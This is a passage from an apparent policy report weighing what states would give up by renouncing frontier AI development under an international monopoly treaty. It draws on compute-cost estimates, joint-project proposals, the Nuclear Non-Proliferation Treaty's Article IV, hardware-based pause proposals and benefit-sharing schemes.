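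A laboratory also spends far more than its final training runs cost. Denain and Wu (2026) estimate in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that OpenAI spent about 5 billion dollars on computing for research and development in 2024, with only about a tenth of that going to final runs for released models. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data and other research. Anthropic spent 8.95 billion dollars on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026). Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the figure for the third quarter at nearly 10 billion. Part of this spending pays for serving customers, but a year at the third quarter's rate would cost more than the Kenyan government's annual budget.

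Only the United States and China have frontier developers, according to *Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?*, a late 2025 essay on an OECD website. In Poleg's figures to August 2026, those two countries account for nearly all the estimated computing power used for frontier models. A stricter definition of "frontier" might include only the United States, because the best Chinese models are usually some months behind.

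### Why an unused right can be valuable

Suppose that having its own frontier model would be worth 4 billion dollars to a middle-sized country. The government thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that in five years it could build one for 2 billion, because methods have improved or partners will share the bill. Otherwise, building will cost 12 billion. (These numbers are only for illustration.)

Suppose frontier AI would be worth 4 billion dollars to a state, with a 20 percent chance that building it costs 2 billion and an 80 percent chance that it costs 12 billion. The average cost is 10 billion dollars (0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 12), so a government that had to decide today would not build. But a government that keeps the right can wait until it knows the cost. If the cost is 2 billion, it builds and gains 2 billion, and if the cost is 12 billion, it does nothing and loses nothing. The right is therefore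 worth 0.2 × 2 billion, or 400 million dollars, which economists call its option value, even though using it now would be foolish.

The right is worth more if foreign suppliers are unreliable. If the country expects foreign companies to cut it off, a model of its own might be worth 10 billion dollars rather than 4 billion, and the right would then be worth 1.6 billion. For a country like Laos, where the chance of ever building cheaply might be one in a thousand, the same calculation values the right at 2 million dollars if a model is worth 4 billion.

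This is a good reply to the claim that an unused right must be worthless, but it doesn't settle whether to keep the right. The middle-sized country can keep its option only if its rivals keep theirs, and the rivals' training runs may endanger the country. Suppose its annual output is $500 billion, and a treaty would lower by 0.1 percentage points the chance of a disaster that wiped out one year's output. That reduction would be worth $500 million on average, which is more than the option is worth. A treaty that expired after five years unless renewed would also preserve much of the option's value, provided its members kept enough chips and engineers to use the option.

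A government can also trade away the right in return for something else. This works best for countries that could plausibly build frontier AI, but others may have something to offer. Paraguay will probably never train a frontier model, but it has abundant hydroelectric power, and a company trying to avoid the treaty might want to put a data centre there. The treaty's founders would want Paraguay's signature for that reason, although less urgently if they already controlled the chips.

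This kind of bargaining power may not last. *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* is a memo by Stanford's Program on Geopolitics, Technology, and Governance, based partly on a June 2026 workshop with the Carnegie Endowment. It lists minerals, cheap energy, a large market and valuable local data as sources of leverage over AI suppliers. But according to the memo, a country may be able to threaten its suppliers only once before they turn elsewhere.

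### Whether building is getting cheaper

The option to build frontier AI later is worth little if the price never falls. The cost of building a model of any fixed size or ability is falling quickly, but the best model in the world is getting more expensive to build.

xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, was the first model in Epoch AI's dataset to use more than 10^26 FLOP. On current trends, Epoch AI expects about 30 such models by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. Below that level, prices are already modest. The Chinese company Moonshot used about 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP to train Kimi K2.5, which it released in January 2026. By Denain and Wu's method, which assumes rented chips at 1.50 to 3 dollars an hour, that works out at somewhere between 7 and 33 million dollars. On Epoch AI's index of overall ability, the model scores 148, just below the 150 of OpenAI's GPT-5,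 which was about six months older.

Moonshot will have spent much more than that on experiments, and it could also learn from the developers ahead of it. Denain and Wu describe how a company behind the frontier can save money by reading what others publish, training on the output of their models, or just knowing that something is possible. Two smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, spent $141 million and $216 million on research computing over about a year. Many governments could afford that, but following the leaders would become much harder if they hid their best systems.

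What a state gives up depends largely on where the treaty sets its limit. A limit of 10^24 FLOP, as in MAGIC and the draft by Scher and colleagues, would ban models that dozens of governments could pay for now. The United Arab Emirates trained Falcon 180B in 2023 with almost four times that much computation. A ban on only the very largest runs would take away an option that most states are losing anyway.

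### Living off other countries' models

A government that can't train a good model can often download one. In May 2026 Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had been about four months behind the best closed ones since January, compared with its estimate of three months in October 2025. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes newer results that show a wider gap on particular skills. They were about seven months behind on a furniture assembly test in September, and six to seven months behind in cyber capabilities in October.

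This gap is difficult to measure. *How far behind are open models* compares public and private tests and concludes that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two.

The newsletter Interconnects adds that such comparisons use simple setups, without the coding software that developers train their models to work with. In practice the gap may matter less than the scores suggest. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues judge in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026) that the Chinese models GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks that made Anthropic rich. A tax office could probably manage with a model that is six months old, but a cyberdefence agency might not.

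The leading open-weight models are mostly Chinese, so this fallback lasts only as long as Chinese companies keep publishing them, and they may stop. In October Epoch AI reported that GLM 5.3 could turn Firefox security fixes into working attacks, for about $1,000 each, before users had received the updates. The blueprint predicts that security agencies will press for an end to such releases as the models grow more dangerous. A monopoly would also end them, unless the international body published its own models. A country that relies on downloads can therefore do well without using its own right to build, as long as others use theirs and publish the results.

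Developers outside the two leading countries have built respectable models. Mistral, which former Google DeepMind and Meta researchers founded in Paris in 2023, released an open-weight model with 675 billion parameters in December 2025. The blueprint cites Mistral, along with DeepSeek, as proof that clever design can produce results comparable to the frontier for less money. But in *The Moonshot*, Leicht (2026) judges that Mistral and Canada's Cohere have come nowhere near the frontier. Mistral's record is decent evidence that a middle power can train a useful model, but not that it can train one of the best.

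### Twenty billion euros or five hundred billion dollars

States that cannot build frontier AI alone might be able to build it together. The blueprint compares four ways for a middle power to get frontier AI: import closed models, adopt open ones, back a national champion or join a multinational partnership. It rates only the partnership as both competitive and good for sovereignty. Sharing makes sense because training a model costs the same however many people use it. The OECD essay compares training to writing a book and use to printing copies, so countries could train a model together and each run their own copy.

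The blueprint names no members and gives no total budget. It relies on more than 20 billion euros of European commitments, including a German supercomputer with 24,000 AI chips and five planned sites with over 100,000 chips each. It says much more investment is probably necessary. It also says that 87 of the 100 most-cited machine learning researchers come from, or work in, countries other than the United States and China. This figure is less encouraging than it sounds because it includes people who left France or India decades ago and are content to stay in California.

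Leicht, who works at the Carnegie Endowment, wrote his proposal in June 2026, just after the American order that switched off Anthropic's newest models. He estimates that a serious attempt would cost about 500 billion dollars over four years:

| Item | Billion dollars |
|---|---|
| About 3 million chips, and data centres for them | 275–300 |
| Payments to win over voters, industries and host regions | 80 |
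| Staff | 65 |
| Rented chips and existing supercomputers to start with | 25 |
| Buying existing AI companies | 25 |
| Electricity and grid improvements | 13 |
| Use of foreign AI agents | 3 |

Leicht admits that his figures could be far off. Epoch AI's estimate of 38 billion dollars for a one-gigawatt data centre would put his 5 to 6 gigawatts at 190 to 228 billion, but he adds a premium for inexperience. The spending a state would have to match is also rising. He based the computing budget on what one major American laboratory had planned, and *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts Anthropic's computing commitments alone at roughly 800 billion dollars.

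His core members are the European Union, Canada and Australia. He doubts that Britain, Japan or South Korea would reliably join, because they depend on the United States for security. Other middle powers could pay for guaranteed access but would not get full votes, which India would probably resent. The project would cost the core members roughly half a per cent of their combined output each year, a sum equal to about 6 per cent of sub-Saharan Africa's output.

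A bigger obstacle than money is that the project would need American chips to build a rival to American AI, and Washington could refuse to sell them. Leicht proposes that members respond by threatening to withhold ASML's machines and other supplies that Nvidia depends on. He also expects Washington to lure members away one at a time with better offers, and American companies to restrict the AI agents that the project's engineers would need at the start. He doesn't think governments will go through with the project. The blueprint is more optimistic, but it also acknowledges that the plan assumes continued access to chips sold mostly by American companies.

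Leicht's budget looks closer to what the frontier requires. If final runs stayed at a tenth of spending on research computing, the laboratory behind the blueprint's 6.6-billion-dollar run in 2028 would spend about 66 billion dollars on that research computing. The blueprint proposes spending less by relying on new methods. These might work, but a richer laboratory could also adopt any that did.

A joint project could still be useful if it fell short. According to the blueprint, it would give members more weight in negotiations over AI, and a half-built laboratory would surely give them more leverage than an unused legal freedom. But the project would also add another competitor to the race, which supporters of a monopoly want to avoid.

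### Access instead of ownership

Song and colleagues think that most governments shouldn't try to own frontier AI at all. They define sovereignty as the ability to make deliberate choices about how a country uses AI, and argue that failing to use the best systems is itself a threat to it. A hospital gains more from a good foreign model than from a poor domestic one. They would have governments secure access to frontier models, spread AI through the economy, build smaller models for local needs and keep enough computing at home for essential services. (The Tony Blair Institute has received large donations from the foundation of Larry Ellison, a founder of Oracle, which sells cloud computing. That is a reason to check the argument, not to dismiss it.)

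If Song and colleagues are right, most states would lose little by giving up building frontier AI. But they also want governments to have a real choice of models and partners, and a monopoly would remove most of that choice at the frontier. Their argument supports giving up the right only if the international body's promise of access is very reliable.

Suppliers' promises have looked weaker since the June order. Stanford's Program on Geopolitics, Technology, and Governance found that foreign reactions centred on Washington's "kill switch", and that many countries don't see the United States as a credible long-term partner. A deal that guarantees access seems most workable for countries with something Washington wants, such as India's data or Brazil's energy, because a country with nothing to offer would be relying on goodwill.

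A middle power with its own AI laboratory would still depend on American chips, but the laboratory would keep running during a dispute with the United States, so even a mediocre domestic fallback has some value.

Leicht disagrees, arguing that a developer a few months behind the frontier is no help if the best models are unavailable, and that if they are available, importing them is cheaper. This leaves out cases in between, such as a short interruption. The June order lasted less than three weeks, and during an interruption like that, a hospital with last year's model is much better off than one with no model. His argument is stronger if the interruption lasts for years and the best models decide wars.

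### Which states hold something of value

The United States and China would give up working industries. Among other countries, the right is worth most to France, Germany, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Canada and India, which have engineers, money or a large market, and could plausibly build something near the frontier with partners. Britain, Japan and South Korea would find it hard to use the right against American wishes, but their dependence on Washington also gives them a reason to want an alternative. The chance that any of these countries will reach the frontier is small, perhaps very small without a joint project, but the stakes are large enough to make the option valuable.

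Australia, Norway and the Gulf states come next. They have energy, capital or both, and their right is valuable mainly because others might want them as hosts or investors. Switzerland has little use for a right to build at the frontier, but a limit as low as 10^24 FLOP would prohibit training runs of a size it has already done.

For most of the roughly 160 countries without an AI data centre, the right to build frontier AI is mostly symbolic. Even if many of them pooled their resources, they would struggle to pay for Leicht's project. Malawi has much more reason to care whether anyone will still publish a frontier model it can download than whether it may train one itself.

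## The nuclear treaty's promise of peaceful technology

If Malawi promised never to train a frontier model, it would want something in return. Governments made a roughly similar bargain in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, under which most of the world gave up nuclear weapons but kept nuclear energy. Supporters of AI treaties cite this precedent because 191 states have joined, while objectors point out that developing countries among them have complained for decades that they never got the technology they expected.

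### Five states and everyone else

The treaty defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had built and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, which means the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. Under Article I, those five may not give nuclear weapons to anyone or help other countries make them. Under Article II, all the other parties promise not to make or acquire them, and under Article III they accept inspections by the IAEA. In return, Article VI commits the parties to negotiate in good faith on nuclear disarmament, and Article IV protects civilian nuclear programmes. Article IV has five parts that matter here:

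- "Nothing in this Treaty shall be interpreted as affecting the inalienable right" of the parties to develop nuclear energy. The treaty doesn't create this right. Goodman (2026), in *The Right to Peaceful Use of Nuclear Energy*, explains that it recognises part of a broader sovereign right that states already had. (Mark Goodman worked on nuclear policy at the American State Department for 30 years.)
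- The right covers research, production and use "for peaceful purposes without discrimination", so poor countries have it as much as rich ones.
- States must exercise it "in conformity with Articles I and II". A government that is secretly building a bomb can't claim Article IV as a defence. The clause leaves out Article III, on inspections, but the parties agreed in 1995 to read it in.
- All parties "undertake to facilitate" the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information, and have a right to take part in it.
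- Parties "in a position to do so" must also help to develop peaceful uses, especially in countries without nuclear weapons and with the needs of developing areas in mind.

In Hohfeld's terms, the first three parts protect a liberty, and the last two come close to giving states a claim, because other parties owe them a duty. This is more than developing countries got in the 1974 Charter, where the wording was "should". But the words "fullest possible" don't specify how much help a country is due, and Ghana can't use them to demand a reactor from France.

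### Why the non-nuclear states insisted

In the 1960s, many governments expected nuclear power to become cheap and to run much of their industry. The United States had encouraged this expectation since President Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" speech at the UN in 1953. West Germany, Japan and Italy feared that a treaty would hold back their nuclear companies, and that inspectors would pass trade secrets to American and Soviet competitors who faced no inspections. Developing countries, including Mexico and Nigeria, wanted the treaty to oblige nuclear powers to help them.

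The first American and Soviet drafts, in 1965, had no article on peaceful energy. The two governments included one in the identical drafts they presented in August 1967, and later strengthened it under pressure from other delegations. They added equipment and materials to the promised exchange only in the last revisions, in May 1968.

According to Goodman, several countries proposed amendments that would have spelled out rights to particular technologies and obligations to supply nuclear fuel, but none succeeded. The United States also made clear that facilitating exchange would not override its export controls or its companies' intellectual property. Article IV was therefore deliberately vague, and countries that signed the treaty in 1968 had reason to know that it did not guarantee them particular technologies or fuel.

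### India's refusal and its reward

India took part in the negotiations and then refused to sign. It had several complaints:

- Countries without nuclear weapons gave them up at once, while the five only promised to negotiate.
- China had tested a bomb in 1964, two years after defeating India in a border war, so it counted as a nuclear power. India would have had to go without a bomb and without any firm guarantee of protection.
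- Inspectors would visit only the countries that had no bombs.
- The treaty also forbade those countries to set off nuclear explosions for civil engineering, such as digging canals, which the five could continue.

India's negotiator, V. C. Trivedi, said in 1967 that countries with civilian programmes could tolerate a "nuclear weapons apartheid" but not an "atomic apartheid" in their economic development. The treaty does discriminate, as he said, and the usual defence is that more countries would have the bomb today if everybody had waited for a treaty that treated them equally. Critics also complained that it denied countries nuclear explosives for civilian work, such as digging canals. That complaint became much less convincing in May 1974, when India exploded a nuclear device it called peaceful, using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for civilian research.

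Exporting countries responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which sets common rules for nuclear sales. In 1992 its members agreed to sell reactors and fuel only to countries that let inspectors into all their nuclear sites, which shut India out. The United States had already stopped supplying fuel to the Indian reactors at Tarapur, despite its contract, because a 1978 American law imposed a similar condition.

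India tested weapons openly in 1998. Ten years later the suppliers exempted it from their rule, after a deal with President George W. Bush. Besides opening its civilian sites to inspectors, India agreed to continue its moratorium on nuclear tests, to follow the suppliers' export rules and to keep enrichment technology away from countries that lacked it. It kept its bombs. India then bought uranium from Russia, Kazakhstan and Canada for reactors that had been running at roughly half capacity for lack of fuel. (American companies had still not started a new reactor there by 2025, partly because an Indian law exposed suppliers to claims after an accident.)

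India got much of what Article IV offers without giving up nuclear weapons, as Article II requires. This precedent could make it harder to persuade states to sign an AI treaty early, since a patient country with a large market might expect a better offer later. But India was cut off from most nuclear trade for decades, and Pakistan asked for the same exemption and didn't get it.

### Whether the right covers enrichment

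Natural uranium contains about 0.7 per cent of the isotope that splits easily. Most power reactors need 3 to 5 per cent, and bombs usually use about 90 per cent. Enrichment plants raise the share by spinning uranium gas in thousands of centrifuges, and the same machines can make fuel or bomb material. Enriching natural uranium to reactor grade takes roughly two thirds of the work needed to reach bomb grade. Reprocessing, which extracts plutonium from used fuel, poses a similar problem.

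The treaty mentions neither process. On the broader reading, a state may enrich uranium as long as inspectors are present and the purpose is peaceful. Goodman supports this reading with the negotiating record. American officials told other delegations that the treaty did not forbid enrichment under inspection, and told the Senate the same in 1968. Goodman considers these statements authoritative because the United States and the Soviet Union had written the text together. Later practice also fits this reading. Brazil, Germany, Japan and the Netherlands all enrich uranium under inspection, and hardly anybody accuses them of breaking the treaty.

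Henry Sokolski and Sharon Squassoni defended the narrower reading in a 2025 article, *Actually, the NPT doesn't guarantee a right to make nuclear fuel*. Supporters of this reading point out that the negotiators rejected amendments that would have guaranteed fuel technology. They also argue that inspections at an enrichment plant can't give enough warning, because a state could expel the inspectors and have bomb material within weeks. If so, such a plant may not be "in conformity" with Article II, however closely inspectors monitor it.

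The broader reading of Article IV seems legally stronger, because a treaty that banned enrichment would presumably have mentioned it. The narrower reading is more persuasive as a warning about the dangers of enrichment than as an account of what the parties agreed to. But even the broader reading gives states less than Iran claims. A state that may enrich uranium still can't require anyone to sell it centrifuges, and it can lose Article IV's protection by working in secret.

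### Controls and fuel banks

The suppliers' rules go further than the treaty. They control ordinary industrial equipment that could help make weapons, and they control enrichment and reprocessing more strictly. Iran Daily's *International agreements as ...* quotes Bertrand Goldschmidt, a former chairman of the IAEA's board, who recalled that until the mid-1970s the treaty banned nuclear explosions and "everything else was allowed". In the newspaper's view, the later restrictions took away what countries had joined the treaty to get.

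Suppliers reply that controls make cooperation easier, because a company can sell a reactor with more confidence that the buyer won't misuse it. Goodman adds that there is little empirical evidence that the controls have infringed anyone's rights. He worked for one of the supplier governments, but he is right that nothing in the treaty forbids such controls.

Suppliers have also tried persuasion. In 2004 Bush offered reliable access to reactor fuel to countries that renounced enrichment and reprocessing, but some governments suspected a trick to deprive them of their rights. The IAEA instead set up a fuel bank in Kazakhstan, which received its first uranium in 2019 and holds 90 tonnes, about enough to fill one large reactor. A country in good standing with the inspectors can buy from the bank if its normal supply fails for political reasons, and it doesn't have to renounce enrichment first.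 Leaving out that requirement made the bank much easier for developing countries to accept but less useful for preventing the spread of enrichment.

In a 2009 agreement with the United States, the United Arab Emirates promised not to enrich uranium or reprocess spent fuel on its territory. It now gets about a quarter of its electricity from four reactors built by a South Korean company. The agreement also gave it the right to ask for new terms if the United States later offered a neighbour a better deal. This is the most successful example of a state giving up the production of nuclear fuel while keeping the use of nuclear power. However, the Emirates could buy fuel from several competing countries, while a state that depended on an AI monopoly would have only one supplier.

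### Iran

Iran signed the treaty on the day it opened for signature, 1 July 1968. In the 1970s the Shah's government bought a stake in a French-led enrichment company and lent a billion dollars to the project. Iran and France fell out after the 1979 revolution, and Iran never received any enriched uranium from the company. Iranian officials have cited this ever since as a reason not to depend on foreign fuel.

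In 2003 the IAEA confirmed that Iran had hidden nuclear work from it, and in 2005 the agency's board found Iran in breach of its inspection agreement. UN sanctions followed. Under the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran agreed to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 per cent and keep no more than 300 kilograms of it for 15 years, in exchange for relief from sanctions. President Trump withdrew the United States from the deal in 2018, and by 2021 Iran was enriching to 60 per cent. The IAEA's board found Iran in breach again on 12 June 2025. Israel attacked the next day, and the United States bombed three nuclear sites later that month.

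Israel and the United States began a new air war against Iran on 28 February 2026. Trump said it was meant to stop Iran from getting a nuclear weapon. According to AP's *Conference at UN to review nuclear nonproliferation treaty fails to reach agreement* (2026), Iran had still not let inspectors into the sites bombed the previous June. Iran insisted its programme was civilian and said the attacks had broken international law.

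The general legal case for a right to enrich uranium is decent, but it is poor when applied to Iran. Power reactors don't need uranium enriched to 60 per cent, and a country that hid its nuclear work for years can't expect others to presume that it is peaceful. Goodman thinks the case depends on the prohibitions and inspection duties in Articles I to III, and hardly at all on Article IV. But the bombing of Iran's nuclear plants may have weakened the treaty's promise for other countries. If a foreign country can bomb a plant soon after inspectors were there, accepting inspections protects a government less than it used to.

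### The 2026 Review Conference

The parties meet about every five years to review the treaty. The 2026 conference ran in New York from 27 April to 22 May. Its president, Vietnam's ambassador Do Hung Viet, said his goal was "to make everyone equally unhappy," according to the UN's *Eleventh NPT Review Conference* (2026). He went through four drafts, but the conference ended without an agreed document, as in 2015 and 2022.

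The first draft referred to Iran's "non-compliance". By the last day, this had been reduced to a bracketed statement that Iran must never develop nuclear weapons (Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations*, 2026). The concern about North Korea and a call for the United States and Russia to negotiate new limits on their arsenals were also gone. Viet told reporters that no one had blocked consensus, but that the sentence on Iran was a very important reason for the failure (NDTV's *UN nuclear treaty review ended without consensus due to US-Iran disputes*).

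Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, concludes that review conferences should not focus on regional disputes. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) also blames the five nuclear powers for resisting serious talks about disarmament. Both explanations are plausible. The parties expressed general support for peaceful nuclear technology under inspection, so this part of the bargain probably did not cause the conference to fail.

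The treaty remains in force, and a failed conference does not change any state's obligations. Still, the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) reports that Viet called a third failure "disastrous for this regime". States that carried out their half of an AI bargain immediately would have reason to worry that they would wait as long for the leading powers to carry out theirs as states have waited under the nuclear treaty.

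### What the promise delivered

The IAEA's annual spending on technical assistance rose from 2.5 million dollars in 1968 to 156 million in 2024. Goodman calculates that the increase is about 50 per cent more than inflation, population growth and new members can explain. The assistance includes helping countries to treat cancer with radiation and to suppress insect pests by releasing sterilised males. But 156 million dollars spread over roughly 150 countries is about a million dollars each, and a single large reactor costs billions.

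Nuclear power has spread from 6 countries in 1968 to 31, mostly through commercial contracts. Africa has one working nuclear power station, in South Africa. The treaty did not cause all of this growth, since the IAEA is eleven years older, and it did not cause the gaps, since many countries lacked the money or the electricity grid for a reactor. Goodman reports that some donors gave extra money specifically to help parties to the treaty. The promise therefore had some effect, most clearly in clinics and on farms.

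### Whether civilian help spreads weapons

Two well-known studies suggest that Article IV may undermine the rest of the treaty. *Spreading Temptation* (2009), by the political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann, examined more than 2,000 civilian nuclear cooperation agreements signed by pairs of countries between 1950 and 2000. Countries with more of these agreements were more likely to start weapons programmes and to build bombs, particularly if they also faced military threats. Fuhrmann argues that civilian help trains scientists and supplies equipment, which makes a bomb look cheaper and more achievable to a government that later feels endangered.

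*Talking Peace, Making Weapons* (2014), by Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow, examines about three decades of the IAEA's own assistance projects, beginning in the early 1970s. It separates help with the nuclear fuel cycle from help in areas such as medicine and farming, and finds that countries that received fuel-cycle assistance were more likely to pursue nuclear weapons.

Both results warrant caution. Only about 15 to 30 countries, depending on the definition, have ever explored or pursued a bomb, so a few cases can change the statistics considerably. A government that already wants a bomb may seek civilian help as a cover, in which case the help is more a result of that ambition than a cause of it. Both studies try to allow for this, but no statistical method can do so completely with so few cases. Fuhrmann also counts signed agreements, some of which led to little trade.

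Another political scientist, Matthew Kroenig, replied to Fuhrmann that help with sensitive steps, such as enrichment and bomb design, matters much more than ordinary civilian cooperation. In *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017), Nicholas Miller found that the link between nuclear power and weapons is overstated. A country with reactors has more technical ability, but outsiders watch it more closely and it has more to lose from sanctions on its fuel and equipment.

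On balance, the evidence suggests that the kind of help a country receives matters a great deal. A pilot enrichment plant brings it much closer to a bomb, while a radiotherapy machine makes almost no difference. With AI, letting a ministry send questions to a model would teach its engineers little about training one. Giving the ministry the model's parameters and a large data centre would teach them more, but it would also give the ministry the most independence.

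### Why the ban treaty repeated the right

In 2017, governments frustrated by slow disarmament adopted a separate treaty that bans nuclear weapons for everyone. Its preamble repeats most of the first paragraph of the earlier treaty's Article IV, including the words "inalienable right". The repetition baffled many campaigners, who saw civilian uranium and plutonium as the raw material for future bombs. In 2022 one campaign group, the Manhattan Project for a Nuclear-Free World, asked the parties to delete the passage.

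Futter and Samuel (2023), in *Accommodating Nutopia*, argue that the treaty would not have been possible without the right to peaceful nuclear technology. Most of the treaty's supporters came from the Global South and the Non-Aligned Movement, a group of 120 states, and many saw nuclear technology as a route to development. The scholar Columba Peoples uses the term "Nutopia" to describe the combination of fear of the bomb and optimism about peaceful nuclear power. Futter and Samuel argue that many of these states would not have signed if the treaty had left out the right or imposed much stricter inspections, and that it might then have struggled to reach the fifty states needed to bring it into force.

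The ban treaty addressed the old complaint about discrimination by applying to everyone, yet its supporters still wanted the right to the technology written down. Developing countries would probably want similar language in an AI treaty, even if it bound the United States and China equally. Some governments may have copied the wording out of habit, since they gave up nothing by including it, and it is hard to prove what they would have done with a different text.

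### Reactors and models

A promise like the nuclear treaty's would be much harder to write for AI. The treaty bans one product of a technology but allows the rest of the industry. A party can design reactors, mine uranium, train engineers and sell what it makes. Under an AI monopoly, members could only use the finished product. The 1946 plan for atomic energy was more like the AI monopoly in this respect, and governments never adopted it.

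Belfield compares training an AI model to enriching uranium, because each turns a scarce and traceable input into something powerful. If the comparison holds, the rest of the two industries line up roughly like this:

| Nuclear energy | AI | Under the nuclear treaty | Under an AI monopoly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enriching uranium | Training a frontier model | Open to any party under inspection, on the broader reading | Reserved for the international body |
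| Running a reactor on imported fuel | Running a copy of a model in a national data centre | Open to any party | Possible if the body releases copies |
| Importing electricity | Sending questions to a model abroad | Open to anyone | The least a member would get |
| Building a bomb | Using a model to attack others | Forbidden to all but five | Forbidden, but hard to separate from ordinary use |

The second row is roughly the Emirates' position, so a monopoly could resemble a respectable nuclear bargain if members ran their own copies of the model. It would be better than the nuclear bargain in one way, because a model isn't used up like reactor fuel and keeps working for as long as the chips last. Members that could only send questions abroad would lose the model as soon as the body cut them off.

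The comparison has other limits. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Critics object that AI is useful across the whole economy, hard to detect, changing fast and mostly in private hands, and that people disagree about how dangerous it is. Hatz replies that researchers often use nuclear history for warnings and ideas, neither of which requires the technologies to be very similar. She cites Boudreaux and colleagues' argument that the superpowers agreed on the nuclear treaty only once each could destroy the other and both wanted to keep the bomb from spreading. The United States and China have no comparable understanding about AI.

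### A treaty about chips

Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement would keep large quantities of advanced chips from any state that an international agency had not approved. It is closer to the nuclear treaty than a monopoly is, because it copies Article III, which lets parties export nuclear material only under inspection, and lets compliant states keep their right to build frontier AI.

The supply of chips is easier to control than the supply of nuclear equipment. Belfield cites estimates that each type of equipment on the nuclear suppliers' list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making advanced chips depend on a single company. Controls would affect fewer than 1 in 400,000 of the world's chips. States also can't rely on stockpiles for long, because new chips soon make the old ones uncompetitive.

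Belfield raises three objections to his own proposal. It would encourage smuggling and home-grown chip industries, draw the same charge of unfairness as the nuclear treaty, and antagonise China. He answers that American export controls already do all of this, and that his plan would at least offer excluded states a way to regain access. That is a fair reply in China's case, but a country that can now buy chips freely would have to start meeting conditions to buy them.

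The plan has no equivalent to the second paragraph of Article IV. The agency would promote access and benefit-sharing, and compliant states would be allowed to buy, but no supplier would have to sell to them. Belfield also thinks the agency would probably consist of American allies without China, so the countries that control the supply would write the standards, much as they do in the Nuclear Suppliers Group. He pairs the agreement with an American-led project that would gradually take in other frontier developers. If that project succeeded, a compliant state might have little reason to use its right to build.

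### Chips that can run a model but not train one

A monopoly would work more smoothly if states could have all the computing power they needed to use AI but none that could train it. In early October 2026, more than two dozen researchers from Berkeley, Stanford, Oxford and elsewhere published a working paper on how to build that separation into hardware. Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday, who co-wrote the paper, summarise this "hardwired pause" in an article published in English in Mint and in Spanish elsewhere as *Cómo podría funcionar una pausa en el desarrollo de la IA*.

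To train a model, chips run data through it, calculate how much each parameter contributed to the error, and adjust the parameters. Using a finished model, which is called inference, requires only the first step. An inference-only chip would do that step quickly and be practically useless for the other two. It could also be limited to models that had passed safety tests. In some designs, an approved model's parameters would be built permanently into the circuits.

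The plan has four main stages:

1. The United States and China, and preferably others, agree to stop making chips that can train frontier models.
2. Factories make inference-only chips instead.
3. Inspectors register the old chips and check that nobody is training on them.
4. Owners phase out the old chips as the new ones arrive, and the pause lasts for perhaps ten years.

Fithian argues in Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* that cheating would be hard to hide, since training OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra probably took more than 100,000 chips for four to six months. He and Holliday assume that both governments want to pause and only need to be sure of each other. They admit that the tools for checking the old chips are still being developed. The Mint article adds that a pause could turn today's developers into privileged monopolists unless regulators restrained them.

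The proposal is for a pause, not a monopoly, but it suggests that training-capable chips could be kept in "internationally governed scientific preserves" for declared research. If one such preserve also trained frontier models, it would in effect be a monopoly.

These chips would appeal strongly to a country like Kenya because, if a hospital in Nairobi owns a chip with the model built in, Washington cannot switch it off by sending a letter, as it did with Anthropic's models in June 2026. A chip that needs regular permission from abroad would not give that protection, so Kenya should care a good deal about which kind it gets.

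The chips would also restrict more than frontier AI development. Fine-tuning is a form of training, and a model fixed in the circuits can't be retrained. Singapore could not easily adapt a model to Indonesian or Thai on such hardware, and Switzerland could not train a successor to Apertus. States could still use small computers, leftover chips or the international preserves, but they would then need somebody's permission to adapt models, which is what many countries need most.

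The forum post *AI breakout time* also points out that using existing models helps researchers build the next ones faster. An approved model running on approved chips could help engineers find training methods that need less hardware, which would allow more training on a small illegal stock of chips. The separation between use and development would probably hold for some years, and for longer if governments paused while models were still fairly weak.

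It also depends on the approved models being safe to use. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on keeping the option to restrain AI, would allow people to run existing systems freely because those systems are not catastrophically dangerous. If developers created systems that were catastrophically dangerous, inspectors would also have to monitor their use, even in small data centres, which the paper says might be prohibitively difficult.

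A pause avoids that problem by freezing the models. A monopoly would keep improving them, so the international body would eventually have to monitor how members used its best models or refuse to release them. Each improvement would also make the models built into chips out of date. According to the hardwired pause proposal, such chips are unattractive today because models are replaced so quickly. Under a monopoly, a member that relied on these chips would need a new shipment for every new model, just as a country without an enrichment plant needs new shipments of fuel.

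## Benefit-sharing as compensation

Supporters of an international monopoly on frontier AI offer benefit-sharing as compensation to states that give up the right to develop it. Benefit-sharing means promising to give other states resources for developing AI, access to AI systems, or part of the money AI earns. It can compensate a state only if it makes up for what the state loses and the state can count on receiving it. For example, a member that needs a new shipment of chips for every new model depends on someone's promise to send it.

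### Three things to share

*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025) sorts the many existing schemes by what each one shares. Most of the schemes assume that American and Chinese companies will keep building frontier AI, and the paper is not about a monopoly.

Development resources are chips, engineers, data and knowledge of training methods. Governments could pay for a shared pool of computing power, as European states did for CERN, and a team in Accra could then apply for time on it. But computing power is of little use without people who know how to train models, and such people often leave. Reportedly, only a fifth of the AI researchers trained in India were still there in 2022. Cloud computing providers can also adjust or withdraw access as needed, which Dennis and colleagues consider an advantage but the team in Accra would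 probably consider a drawback.

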